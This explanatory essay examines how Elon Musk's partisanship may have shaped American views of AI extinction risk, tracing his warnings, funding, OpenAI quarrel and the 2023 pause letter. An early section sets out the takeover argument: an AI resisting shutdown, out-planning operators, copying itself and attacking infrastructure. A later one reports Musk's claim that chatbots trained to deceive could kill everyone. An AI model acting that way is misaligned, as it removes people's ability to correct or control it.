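# Elon Musk, the American right and the politics of AI extinction risk

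## How a messenger can give a risk a party label

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, owns the social network X, and in 2023 founded an AI company, xAI, which SpaceX later absorbed. He has warned since 2014 that artificial intelligence could end humanity, and in recent years he has usually put the odds at 10 to 20 percent. His money and influence helped return Donald Trump to the presidency, as The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* recounts, and he became one of Trump's best-known allies. In September 2026, however, Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax", as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

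The effect of this combination on public opinion is unclear. Musk may have spread the worry among Republicans, or made Democrats distrust it. He may also have changed very little, since most people hear about AI from many other sources.

### The argument for extinction risk

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans, as distinct from harms such as job loss or fraud. The usual argument starts with companies trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, including designing better AI, so that progress could outpace anyone's ability to check it. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intended. A system with some other goal would have reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't achieve that goal while off. If it could also out-plan its operators, copy itself to other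 computers and attack infrastructure or develop weapons, people might be unable to regain control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes this route and another, in which people turn a very powerful AI into a weapon. In the interview *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk summarizes the argument by saying that nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

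People in the field call their personal estimate of the danger p(doom). These guesses vary widely. Axios lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, gives 10 to 20 percent and adds that anyone who offers such a number is going on gut feeling. Musk's figure is therefore unremarkable among people who worry about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a large survey of machine-learning authors in which roughly 40 percent saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes.

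Musk has not always applied the 10 to 20 percent figure to the same outcome, though. At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, he gave it as the chance that AI ends humanity, according to Windows Central, and said that the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. In Riyadh in October 2024, according to Protothema's *Shocking statement from Musk* (2024), he gave the same odds of AI "going very badly", which need not mean extinction. When The Economist's editor asked him in July 2026 whether he still believed the number, he said that the risk was "not zero" and, when pressed, talked about the heat death of the universe. Two months later the Republican senator Ted Cruz repeated the earlier figure and said Musk had told it to him, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Fortune (2026), meanwhile, described Musk as consistently painting AI's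 future as a utopia. Anyone measuring his influence has to consider that his audience has heard both warnings and optimism about AI from him.

### Party coding and source cues

Party coding occurs when the public comes to see a concern as belonging to one political party. A source cue is the effect that a speaker's identity, as distinct from the message, has on an audience. Source cues can lead to party coding because few voters have time to study a new issue, and it is quicker to ask which side supports it.

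For some years, that shortcut did not work for AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied the period from 2019 to 2022, when American states were writing their first AI laws. They surveyed 129 state legislators and traced how bills had passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Support often crossed party lines. They attributed this to the issue being new, with no settled coalitions and no agreed definition of the problem, so sponsors could present a bill in whatever way drew the least opposition.

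Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can end such a truce. The first is how the problem is defined, since a bill about racial bias in policing appeals to different loyalties than a bill about competition with China. The second is the proposed remedy. A new tax on robots, for example, revives old disputes about the size of government. The third is the existing policy field in which the issue is placed, because the parties already hold fixed positions on criminal justice or consumer protection. The fourth, the choice of advocates, is the one that applies to Musk. Academics with credibility in both parties can keep an issue from becoming partisan, whereas advocates whom the public links to one party, such as technology executives, can provoke opposition from the other.

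That is more a hypothesis about Musk than evidence about him. The legislators answered in late 2021 and early 2022, only about 2 percent of those invited took part, and the bills dealt with matters such as insurance pricing, not human extinction. Still, the public seems to have been slow to divide along party lines over AI. In Trump's second term, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, and more people answered "about the same" on AI regulation than on any other policy area.

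Experiments on other subjects show that a party cue alone can make people less receptive to a proposal or argument. Ma and Miles (2025) described a hypothetical free trade agreement to Americans and varied at random which party backed it. Support fell when people learned that the opposing party was in favour, or that their own was against. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found a similar effect when the source was a chatbot. In that experiment, with 2,144 participants, a chatbot that argued against people's misconceptions persuaded them 28 percent less when they had first read that it was biased against their party.

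### Separating the words from the speaker

It is usually hard to tell whether a politician is persuading supporters or repeating what they already think, because a poll looks the same in either case. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, avoided this problem by holding a speech fixed and changing who delivered it.

The experiment used presidential speeches about immigration. Barack Obama in 2014 and Trump in 2019 had each given a televised address that offered protection to some immigrants and promised a harder line on others, so the researchers could take one pro-immigrant and one anti-immigrant excerpt from each. An actor recorded the same four excerpts word for word. Some participants heard the president, whom the survey named. Others heard the actor and were told only that the words came from a presidential speech. Two more groups heard Obama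 or Trump pardoning a Thanksgiving turkey, which tested whether simply hearing a president shifts opinions on immigration. A control group heard nothing.

The final sample was 13,099 people, 7,125 of them Democrats and 5,974 Republicans, in the weeks around the 2020 election. The researchers assigned them at random, within each party, to the eleven groups, and afterwards averaged their answers to 16 questions about immigration into an index from 0 to 1. Writing $P(\omega)$ for the average belief in the control group, $P(\omega|m)$ for the belief of those who heard message $m$ from the actor, and $P(\omega|m,s)$ for those who heard it from the named speaker $s$, they split the total effect in two:

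$$\ln\frac{1+P(\omega|m,s)}{1+P(\omega)}=\ln\frac{1+P(\omega|m)}{1+P(\omega)}+\ln\frac{1+P(\omega|m,s)}{1+P(\omega|m)}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the words. The second is what the speaker's identity adds to them, in other words the source cue. (The 1s are there so that people who score zero on the index stay in the calculation.)

The immigration speeches moved beliefs by about 2 to 8 percent in the direction of the message, while the turkey speeches had no effect. In nearly all cases, most of the shift came from the words, even though the excerpts were emotional political talk with hardly a fact in them. The speaker's name mattered only when a party's own leader spoke against the party's line. Trump's pro-immigrant speech moved Republicans by 6.9 percent, and 60 percent of that shift came from knowing that the speaker was Trump. Obama's anti-immigrant speech moved Democrats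 by 7.6 percent, and 44 percent of that shift came from his name. Trump's name added nothing when he told Republicans what they expected to hear from him, and neither president's name added anything with the other party's voters.

Afrouzi and colleagues explain the pattern with a product of two quantities:

$$(1-P(s|m))\times(P(\omega|s,m)-P(\omega|\neg s,m))$$

The left-hand factor is surprise, or how unlikely listeners thought it was that this speaker would say this. The right-hand factor is how much more weight they give this speaker than they would give anyone else who might have said it. Because the two multiply, a trusted leader who says the expected thing has no extra influence, and neither does a surprising speaker whom the audience considers no more reliable than others. The researchers could measure surprise directly by asking people who had heard the actor to guess which president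 had given the speech. They could measure reliability only indirectly, by whether people called themselves fans of Trump or Obama.

When leaders gave their own voters the usual party message, the words themselves widened the gap between the parties by 11 percent. So an issue can split along party lines just because Republicans mostly hear one argument and Democrats mostly hear another, even if no one defers to a famous name.

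It is uncertain how far this applies to Musk. The researchers measured beliefs within a single survey, so they cannot tell how long the shifts lasted. The parties had fixed positions on immigration long before 2020, but not on AI, and the researchers suggest that leaders' influence may be meaningful on new issues, where nobody yet expects either side to take a particular position. The experiment also tested two presidents, whereas Musk has never led a party. His warning should not surprise anyone who knows he has repeated it since 2014, but it might surprise a Republican who knows him only as Trump's ally.

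### The tech right and the populist right

"Republicans" is too coarse a category for this subject because the right is divided over AI. The tech right consists of investors and executives allied with Trump who mostly want fast AI development and few rules. It includes David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, and Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has sent Congress its own plan for a federal AI law. Basu reports that Sacks attributes the alarm over AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". The populist right consists of Trump supporters who are hostile to large technology companies. Many of these supporters want AI restrained, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the group's clearest advocate in Congress.

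Their sharpest quarrel is over preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. The White House wants it, but Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes it, and the administration has told Republicans in Utah that it objects to their AI safety bill, as Politico's *Poll* (2026) describes. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, which draws on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, found that voters agreed more with strongly worded statements on AI by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by Andreessen. Trump voters in Republican states were also less likely to back candidates who favour preemption. The institute itself opposes preemption, and much of its survey concerns children, jobs and legal liability, which voters can care about without having any view on extinction.

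Musk belongs with the tech right by his work and the company he keeps, but his warnings about AI are closer to what Hawley's supporters want to hear. A Republican who takes cues from "our side" could find either attitude to AI there.

### Four accounts of Musk's effect

There are at least four ways to describe what Musk did to public worry about extinction, and each predicts something different in the polls.

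1. He moved the concern rightward. Republicans who had come to trust him took the danger more seriously, so Republicans' worry rises relative to Democrats'.
2. He kept the concern bipartisan. With a Trump ally among those sounding the alarm, Republicans had no reason to write it off as a Democratic cause, and the gap between the parties stays small.
3. He discredited it on the left. Democrats who disliked Musk came to doubt the things he warned about, so Democrats' worry falls.
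4. He made little difference beside Trump and events. The gap follows Trump's position, and news about AI moves both parties together.

Polls will not cleanly separate these possibilities. If the gap in worry shifts toward Republicans, Musk could equally have persuaded the right or put off the left, so the level of worry within each party matters more than the difference between them. Those levels can also mislead, because if frightening news makes everyone more worried, a loss of trust among Democrats may show only as a slower rise. A small gap is also ambiguous, since it could appear if Musk had bridged the parties or if nobody had given voters a cue at all.

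Experiments on other issues do not settle which account to expect. If Democrats discount a warning because Musk gives it, his name must make the message less persuasive to them. Ma and Miles found that kind of penalty for trade policy, but Afrouzi and colleagues found no significant one when voters heard the other party's president. The evidence for Trump's predominance is stronger among his own voters. In a Politico and Public First experiment, which Particle.news summarised in *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*, his endorsement moved his supporters more than endorsements from Republican lawmakers did, on some measures more than twice as much. On AI itself there is so far mostly conjecture. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) says Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made clear where the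 political factions stand, and Axios (2026) suggests that his enthusiasm may be reassuring some Republicans about the technology.

The wording of poll questions adds another difficulty. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* explains that by mid-2024 "AI safety" could mean preventing extinction, preventing racial bias or, in Musk's usage, removing "woke" limits on what a chatbot may say. A Republican and a Democrat could both tell a pollster that they favour it and mean entirely different things. Questions that name extinction or loss of control are a better guide, particularly if they were asked when Musk and Trump held opposing positions, because only then would the two men's influence move Republican opinion in different directions.

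## 2014 to 2018: a donor and alarm-raiser without a party

When Musk began warning about AI, voters had little reason to connect him with either party. He picked up the worry from people in the technology industry, and for several years he argued about it mostly with them.

### How Musk came to the subject

In 2012 Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, describes their conversation at the SpaceX factory. Musk said he was building rockets to Mars so that human consciousness could survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk considered this silently for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

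He soon began warning Larry Page, the Google co-founder at whose house he often stayed, about the danger. Page thought that machines overtaking people would simply be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of being biased in favour of his own species. Isaacson places this quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, but Musk dated it to 2015 in court testimony (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The dates conflict unless Page made the accusation more than once.

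At the end of 2013 Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind, and he tried to raise the money to stop the deal. He told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. The attempt failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014. So from early on, Musk feared both that nobody would be able to control a very capable AI and that the wrong person would control it.

His public warnings began that summer. In June he told the business channel CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, to keep an eye on the technology rather than to make money. He mentioned the film *Terminator*, and when the interviewers asked what anyone could do about such dangers, he said he didn't know. When they suggested escaping to Mars, he replied that the AI would follow people there "pretty quickly". Readers of the online forum LessWrong discussed the exchange in *Elon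 Musk interested in AI safety*.

On 3 August he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might happen once machines surpass humans in general intelligence. AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", he wrote, in posts that Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced. He also said it was increasingly probable that humanity was only the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

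The best-known remark came on 24 October, when an audience member at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked Musk about AI and he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". He guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and Silicon Republic reported that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight.

### The gift to the Future of Life Institute

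In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation founded the year before to reduce risks to humanity's survival. Volunteers still ran it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015). The institute had just held a conference on the future of AI, which Musk attended, and published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Its signatories included DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

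Musk said he donated because leading researchers said AI safety was important and he agreed with them. This put the scientists in the lead, with Musk supporting them, which by Jacobson and colleagues' reasoning should help keep an issue out of party politics.

The institute invited proposals from individuals, small teams and groups that wanted to set up research centres, and almost 300 applied. It chose 37 projects to share about $7 million over up to three years, after what its president, Tegmark (2015), called a "grueling expert review" in *And the winners are…*. The money came from Musk and from Open Philanthropy, a funder that also worked on AI risk, which recommended $1,186,000 for the round. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of the Musk-backed programme for whichever areas later looked most promising.

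The grants varied greatly in size. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions several, the largest being $1.5 million for a policy research centre run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. A study of how to keep AI weapons under human control received $136,000. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported a grant of $49,310 that would help pay for one part-time researcher.

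Only some of this work dealt directly with extinction. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian nonprofit, on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values. Three other projects developed ways for AI systems to learn what people want by watching what people do. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on systems that could explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, worked on systems that could recognise situations they weren't built for. A Stanford project studied the economic effects of AI. Engineers would want much of this even if they dismissed the extinction argument, which probably made the programme easier for mainstream researchers to join.

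### OpenAI and the quarrel over control

Musk also met President Obama alone in May 2015, explained the risk and suggested regulation. Musk told Isaacson that Obama "got it" but was not going to do anything about it.

That same month Sam Altman, a technology investor, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In December the two men and several researchers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory with Altman and Musk as co-chairs.

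In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said that human-level AI could bring enormous benefit or enormous damage, and that a leading laboratory should therefore put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. It promised to share any patents and to encourage its researchers to publish their work. According to Isaacson, Musk and Altman had also concluded that many competing AI systems would be safer than a few owned by large corporations, because the systems would keep one another in check. This reasoning addresses Musk's fear of Google better than his fear of extinction, because if one uncontrollable system is enough to kill everyone, each additional developer increases the risk.

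The backers had no common politics. They included Reid Hoffman, a prominent Democratic donor, and Peter Thiel, who would endorse Trump the following year.

OpenAI announced that its funders had together committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. The figure came from Musk. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk emailed that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. OpenAI (2024) published that email after Musk sued the company, and said that it had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk had claimed in 2023 to have given $100 million. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified in 2026 to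 giving $38 million "in strict monetary terms" and said he had also contributed his ideas and reputation.

The founders fell out over control. By early 2017 they had realised that advanced AI would need billions of dollars' worth of computing, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. That summer they agreed with Musk to create a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and hold most of the shares. In a September 2017 email released by OpenAI (2024), he proposed appointing four directors himself, with three seats for Altman, Brockman and the research director, Ilya Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as new investors joined the board.

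Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting, but on 20 September they told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over the most powerful AI. They pointed out that he feared Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship, and said it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. He answered within ten minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying a nonprofit. In court, he said that they had gone back on an agreement and really wanted as large a shareholding as possible for themselves.

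In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He favoured attaching it to Tesla, which could pay for the research, but the others refused. He left the board in February and told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. (Musk's later lawsuit over the for-profit company failed in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.)

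OpenAI released most of these emails to defend itself, but they still show Musk treating the race with Google as urgent and his own authority as part of the solution. The public knew almost nothing about the dispute at the time, so it can't have had much effect on how people heard his warnings.

### Money for both parties

Musk's political donations in these years offered voters no clear cue either. He gave to Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, and to George W. Bush and House Republicans. The amounts were modest for someone of his wealth, and his companies did plenty of business with the government whichever party was in power. When people criticized his gift to a House Republican fund in the summer of 2018, he replied that he was a registered independent, politically moderate and not a conservative.

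Shortly before the 2016 election, Musk told CNBC that Trump was not the right person for the job. After the election he nonetheless joined two of Trump's business advisory councils, one on economic policy and one on manufacturing. He defended joining as a chance to argue for action on climate change and a more open immigration policy. He resigned from both councils on 1 June 2017, when Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

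### The speech to the governors

Six weeks later Musk addressed the bipartisan National Governors Association at its meeting in Rhode Island. His host on stage was Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada, where Tesla had built a huge battery factory. Musk told the governors that he had access to the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned about it. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, found him unusually subdued. Musk warned that AI was a threat to civilization as a whole, would threaten all human jobs and could start a war by manipulating information.

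Musk wanted AI regulated early because governments usually write rules only after a technology has done harm, which he thought would be too late with AI. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* quotes him as saying that people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people". John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, also took from the speech that regulating an industry once it has grown up means taking something away from people who already have it, and that they will resist.

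Hickenlooper was impressed. In an NPR interview included in KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he said that you could have heard a pin drop, and that he had thought about the warning more than anything else discussed at the meeting. He suggested that governors from both parties work through possible solutions together. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was less receptive. He told Musk that he had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations and was surprised to hear a proposal for new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with".

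Ducey's objection had merit, because rules written before anyone understands a danger may miss it or burden harmless work. When both governors pressed Musk for specifics, he said government should begin by understanding the technology better, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*. He wanted a regulatory body to do this, and repeated in August that study should come first. This partly met Ducey's objection, but left open what the body should forbid once it had learned enough.

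The two replies fit the parties' usual attitudes to regulation, though two governors are far too few to establish a pattern. Ducey objected to Musk's proposed remedy but did not dismiss the danger or question his motives. Two Democratic governors, Gina Raimondo of Rhode Island and Dannel Malloy of Connecticut, also met Musk privately and discussed whether Tesla could sell cars directly to customers.

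### Sceptics, admirers and jokes about robots

Researchers disagreed about the warnings on technical grounds. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, told NPR in 2017 that people who predict a robot takeover are projecting human traits onto machines. He argued that the desire to dominate comes not from intelligence but from testosterone, which AI systems won't have. This is a good reply to the fear of power-hungry robots familiar from films, but a weaker one to the argument that a machine would resist being switched off, since that requires no wish to dominate anyone.

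People who took the risk seriously worried that Musk was helping to confuse the two. In the LessWrong discussion of his CNBC interview, one reader thought that mentioning *Terminator* would lead intelligent people to dismiss the subject, while another hoped that Musk's fear might lead him to fund useful research. Others complained that he had invested in companies that were building AI without making it safe. When his institute announced the grants funded by Musk, Tegmark said that the *Terminator* scenario was a distraction from the real issues.

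Journalists found the subject funny as often as frightening. *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (Dowd, 2014), a New York Times column, moved from a television film about flying sharks to "rampaging robots" and Musk's fear of them. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that he had donated $10 million to help save the world, "or so he thinks". *We’re summoning the demon* (2014), in the left-wing magazine Salon, simply reported that he wanted people to be careful and favoured strict regulation. The jokes were about science fiction and eccentric billionaires. Ducey's complaint about regulation was the closest to a partisan response, but a conservative governor could have made it about almost any new industry.

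## 2022 to 2023: the turn to the right, the pause letter and "woke AI"

On 18 May 2022 Musk told voters which party he supported, which his donations had never made clear. He tweeted that he had voted for Democrats in the past because they were mostly "the kindness party", but that they had become "the party of division & hate" and he would now vote Republican. He had already agreed to buy Twitter and promised to lift its ban on Trump, as Jin (2022) reported in *Tesla's Musk says he 'can no longer support' Democrats, 'will vote Republican'*.

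Musk opposed President Biden's main spending bill and a Democratic plan to tax billionaires, and in January 2022 he called Biden "a damp sock puppet in human form" (Fortune, 2022). In June he backed Ron DeSantis for president, though he also talked about funding centrists from every party. In October he completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter, later renamed X. The day before the November midterm elections, he urged independents to vote Republican, according to another Fortune report (2022).

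Musk was not yet Trump's ally in May 2023, when he told CNBC (2023) that he had voted for Biden in 2020, that Biden had won, and that he wished the country could have "a normal human being" as president.

### How each party's voters reacted

*Elon Musk Favorability Over Time By Party*, published by The Dispatch in 2025, shows the change in his reputation over eight rounds of a poll. The figures are percentages, with favourable views first and unfavourable second.

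| Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 31 / 37 | 63 / 11 |
| May 2022 | 24 / 51 | 64 / 13 |
| October 2022 | 27 / 50 | 55 / 20 |
| January 2023 | 18 / 63 | 64 / 18 |
| February 2023 | 20 / 59 | 61 / 20 |
| November 2024 | 15 / 75 | 79 / 11 |
| January 2025 | 17 / 71 | 71 / 14 |
| February 2025 | 13 / 82 | 75 / 16 |

Democrats turned against Musk quickly, while Republicans liked him about as much in early 2023 as they had before he announced his move to the right. His ratings among Republicans rose well above that level only after he had campaigned for Trump. So if Musk made Republicans more worried about AI in 2022 and 2023, he did it with trust he already had. The drop in his ratings among Democrats fits better with the idea that he discredited concern about AI on the left, although people can dislike Musk without doubting what he says about AI.

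Politics may not have been the only reason Musk became less popular with Democrats. Morning Consult's *Elon Musk Loses Luster With the Left Amid His GOP Flirtations* (2022) reports that unfavourable views of him among Democratic voters rose from 37 to 59 percent between April and June 2022. In those months Musk also faced an allegation of sexual misconduct, which he denied, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to have heard about it.

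Trust comes closer to what makes someone persuasive. The COVID States Project's *Twitter, Social Media, and Elon Musk* found that in the winter of 2022–23, 53 percent of Republicans and 24 percent of Democrats trusted Musk at least somewhat "to do what is right". Those Democrats might still have listened to him.

His involvement also seems to have changed how people saw Twitter. Morning Consult's *Twitter Is Gaining Trust With Republicans, but Losing It With Democrats* (2023) found that the share of Democrats with a favourable view of it fell from 47 percent in December 2021 to 33 percent in November 2022, while the Republican share rose from 29 percent to 35 percent by April 2023. Unlike the case for AI risk, though, Twitter was owned and controlled by Musk, and his changes to how it worked gave users reasons besides his name to reconsider it.

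Republicans' later enthusiasm for Musk depended partly on Trump. After the two men fell out in June 2025, the share of Republicans with a favourable view of Musk dropped from 76 to 67 percent within a week, according to The Hill's *Musk favorability among Republicans drops after Trump feud*.

### The pause letter

Musk's new politics were therefore well known when he next signed a prominent warning about AI. This was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, whose first research grants Musk had funded, and it became known as the pause letter. It was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

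The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. The rules would have to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

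The signatories also asked for new regulators, government tracking of very large computing facilities, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. Their reasons went well beyond extinction. They asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate all jobs, replace humanity with nonhuman minds, or take control of civilization. They wrote that such decisions should not fall to "unelected tech leaders", although Musk, who signed the letter, was one himself.

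Musk signed the pause letter but didn't write it. Staff at the Future of Life Institute drafted it after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. Musk told CNBC that the request came from his friend Max Tegmark, the institute's president.

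Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were false, because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to verify names.

Musk had financial ties to the institute, but they are easy to overstate. Reuters first called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, then corrected this to "a major donor", without giving a total. Musk's best-known gift was still the $10 million he gave in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute far more, $665.8 million in cryptocurrency according to InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks the funding of nonprofits. By 2023 the institute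 could probably have managed without Musk's money.

The sharpest early criticism came from researchers who study harms that AI already causes. Reuters reported objections from four experts whose work the letter cited. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also said that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute answered that regulators could measure this by the amount of computation used in training, and said it also took present harms seriously.

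Another of the four, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about propaganda and untruth when researchers were reporting more misinformation on Twitter since he bought it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work the letter also cited, defended the letter, saying it was sensible to prepare for unlikely disasters. The argument was about which harms deserved attention and whether Musk was a hypocrite, not a dispute between Democrats and Republicans.

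The pause did not happen, and companies kept training larger models. The institute still credited the letter with adding to the pressure for rules. In the same week as the letter, UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, called on governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. An American nonprofit also asked the Federal Trade Commission that week to stop OpenAI from releasing new GPT models.

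### A signatory with his own AI company

On 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, Musk had registered a company called X.AI Corp. in Nevada. Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) gives the date from the state's records. It was no secret that he wanted to compete with OpenAI, since Prakash (2023), in *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the 'woke' A.I. company*, had passed on a report of his plans in February. But he did not tell the letter's readers that the company already existed. (A live report from the 2026 trial between Musk and OpenAI, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, puts the signature shortly before the incorporation, which does not fit the Nevada record.)

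Critics suspected Musk wanted to hold up his competitors. A six-month halt would have reduced OpenAI's lead, while a new company with no model close to GPT-4 could have used those months to hire engineers and buy computers without breaking the pause.

Tegmark called the suspicion "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that the letter was "not about one company". The institute also argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. This answers the charge that the institute was serving Musk's interests, but it is a less convincing defence of Musk, who could benefit from a delay without fully catching up.

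When CNBC's David Faber asked about the pause letter in May, Musk said he had known the call for a pause "would be futile" but had wanted to put his recommendation on the record. Faber then asked about X.AI. Musk said it was not the time to discuss it and talked about Tesla's progress in self-driving instead. In court three years later, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk why he had not disclosed the company when he signed the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories.

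If he really expected no pause, he can't have been relying on one to help his company. That makes the most cynical explanation less likely, and so do his warnings about AI, which began almost nine years before he had a rival laboratory to promote. But his answer also makes his signature look less like a serious attempt to stop anyone, including himself. Neither of his replies explains why he kept quiet about the company.

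### How a "politically correct" AI might kill everyone

The new company also changed how Musk talked about the danger. He had called ChatGPT "scary good" when OpenAI released it in November 2022, but he soon began to complain that it was "woke". The word once meant alert to racial injustice, and conservatives now use it for progressive views on race and gender that they consider overbearing. Musk came to argue that such views could make an AI lethal.

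Companies train a chatbot on an enormous amount of text, then adjust it to avoid answers they consider offensive. Musk thinks that OpenAI went further and taught ChatGPT to prefer progressive answers to true ones. In December 2022 he tweeted that training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly", a line quoted in *Elon Musk vs the woke mind virus* (Slobodian and Tarnoff, 2026).

Musk made the argument to a large conservative audience in April 2023, in a two-part interview with Tucker Carlson on Fox News. He said that ChatGPT's developers were training it to be politically correct, and that one path to an AI dystopia was "to train AI to be deceptive".

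Musk did not explain why anyone would die until a later version of this argument, which the talk-radio station AM 570 The Answer reported in *Musk issues woke AI warning*. He said that when people asked some chatbots whether global thermonuclear war was worse than misgendering (referring to a transgender person as the wrong gender), the chatbots chose misgendering. A very powerful AI that ranked the two harms this way might look for a completely certain way to prevent misgendering. The only one is to kill all humans, because nobody would be left to misgender or be misgendered.

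Musk's remedy was a truth-seeking AI he called TruthGPT. In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he says that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because they are "an interesting part of the universe". xAI later released its chatbot as Grok.

He still made the older argument. When Carlson asked whether AI could take control and become impossible for people to turn off, Musk answered "absolutely", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Video News Clips*. He also asked for government oversight and said that AI had "the potential of civilizational destruction".

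In the older argument, however, developers cannot reliably give a powerful AI the goals they want it to have, which is a reason for every company to slow down until someone solves that technical problem. In the newer one, developers can do this but choose bad goals, which is a reason to put different people in charge, and so to found xAI. The newer argument also resembles Musk's complaint about Larry Page a decade earlier, when Musk feared that the wrong person would control AI.

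### A safety argument with a political example

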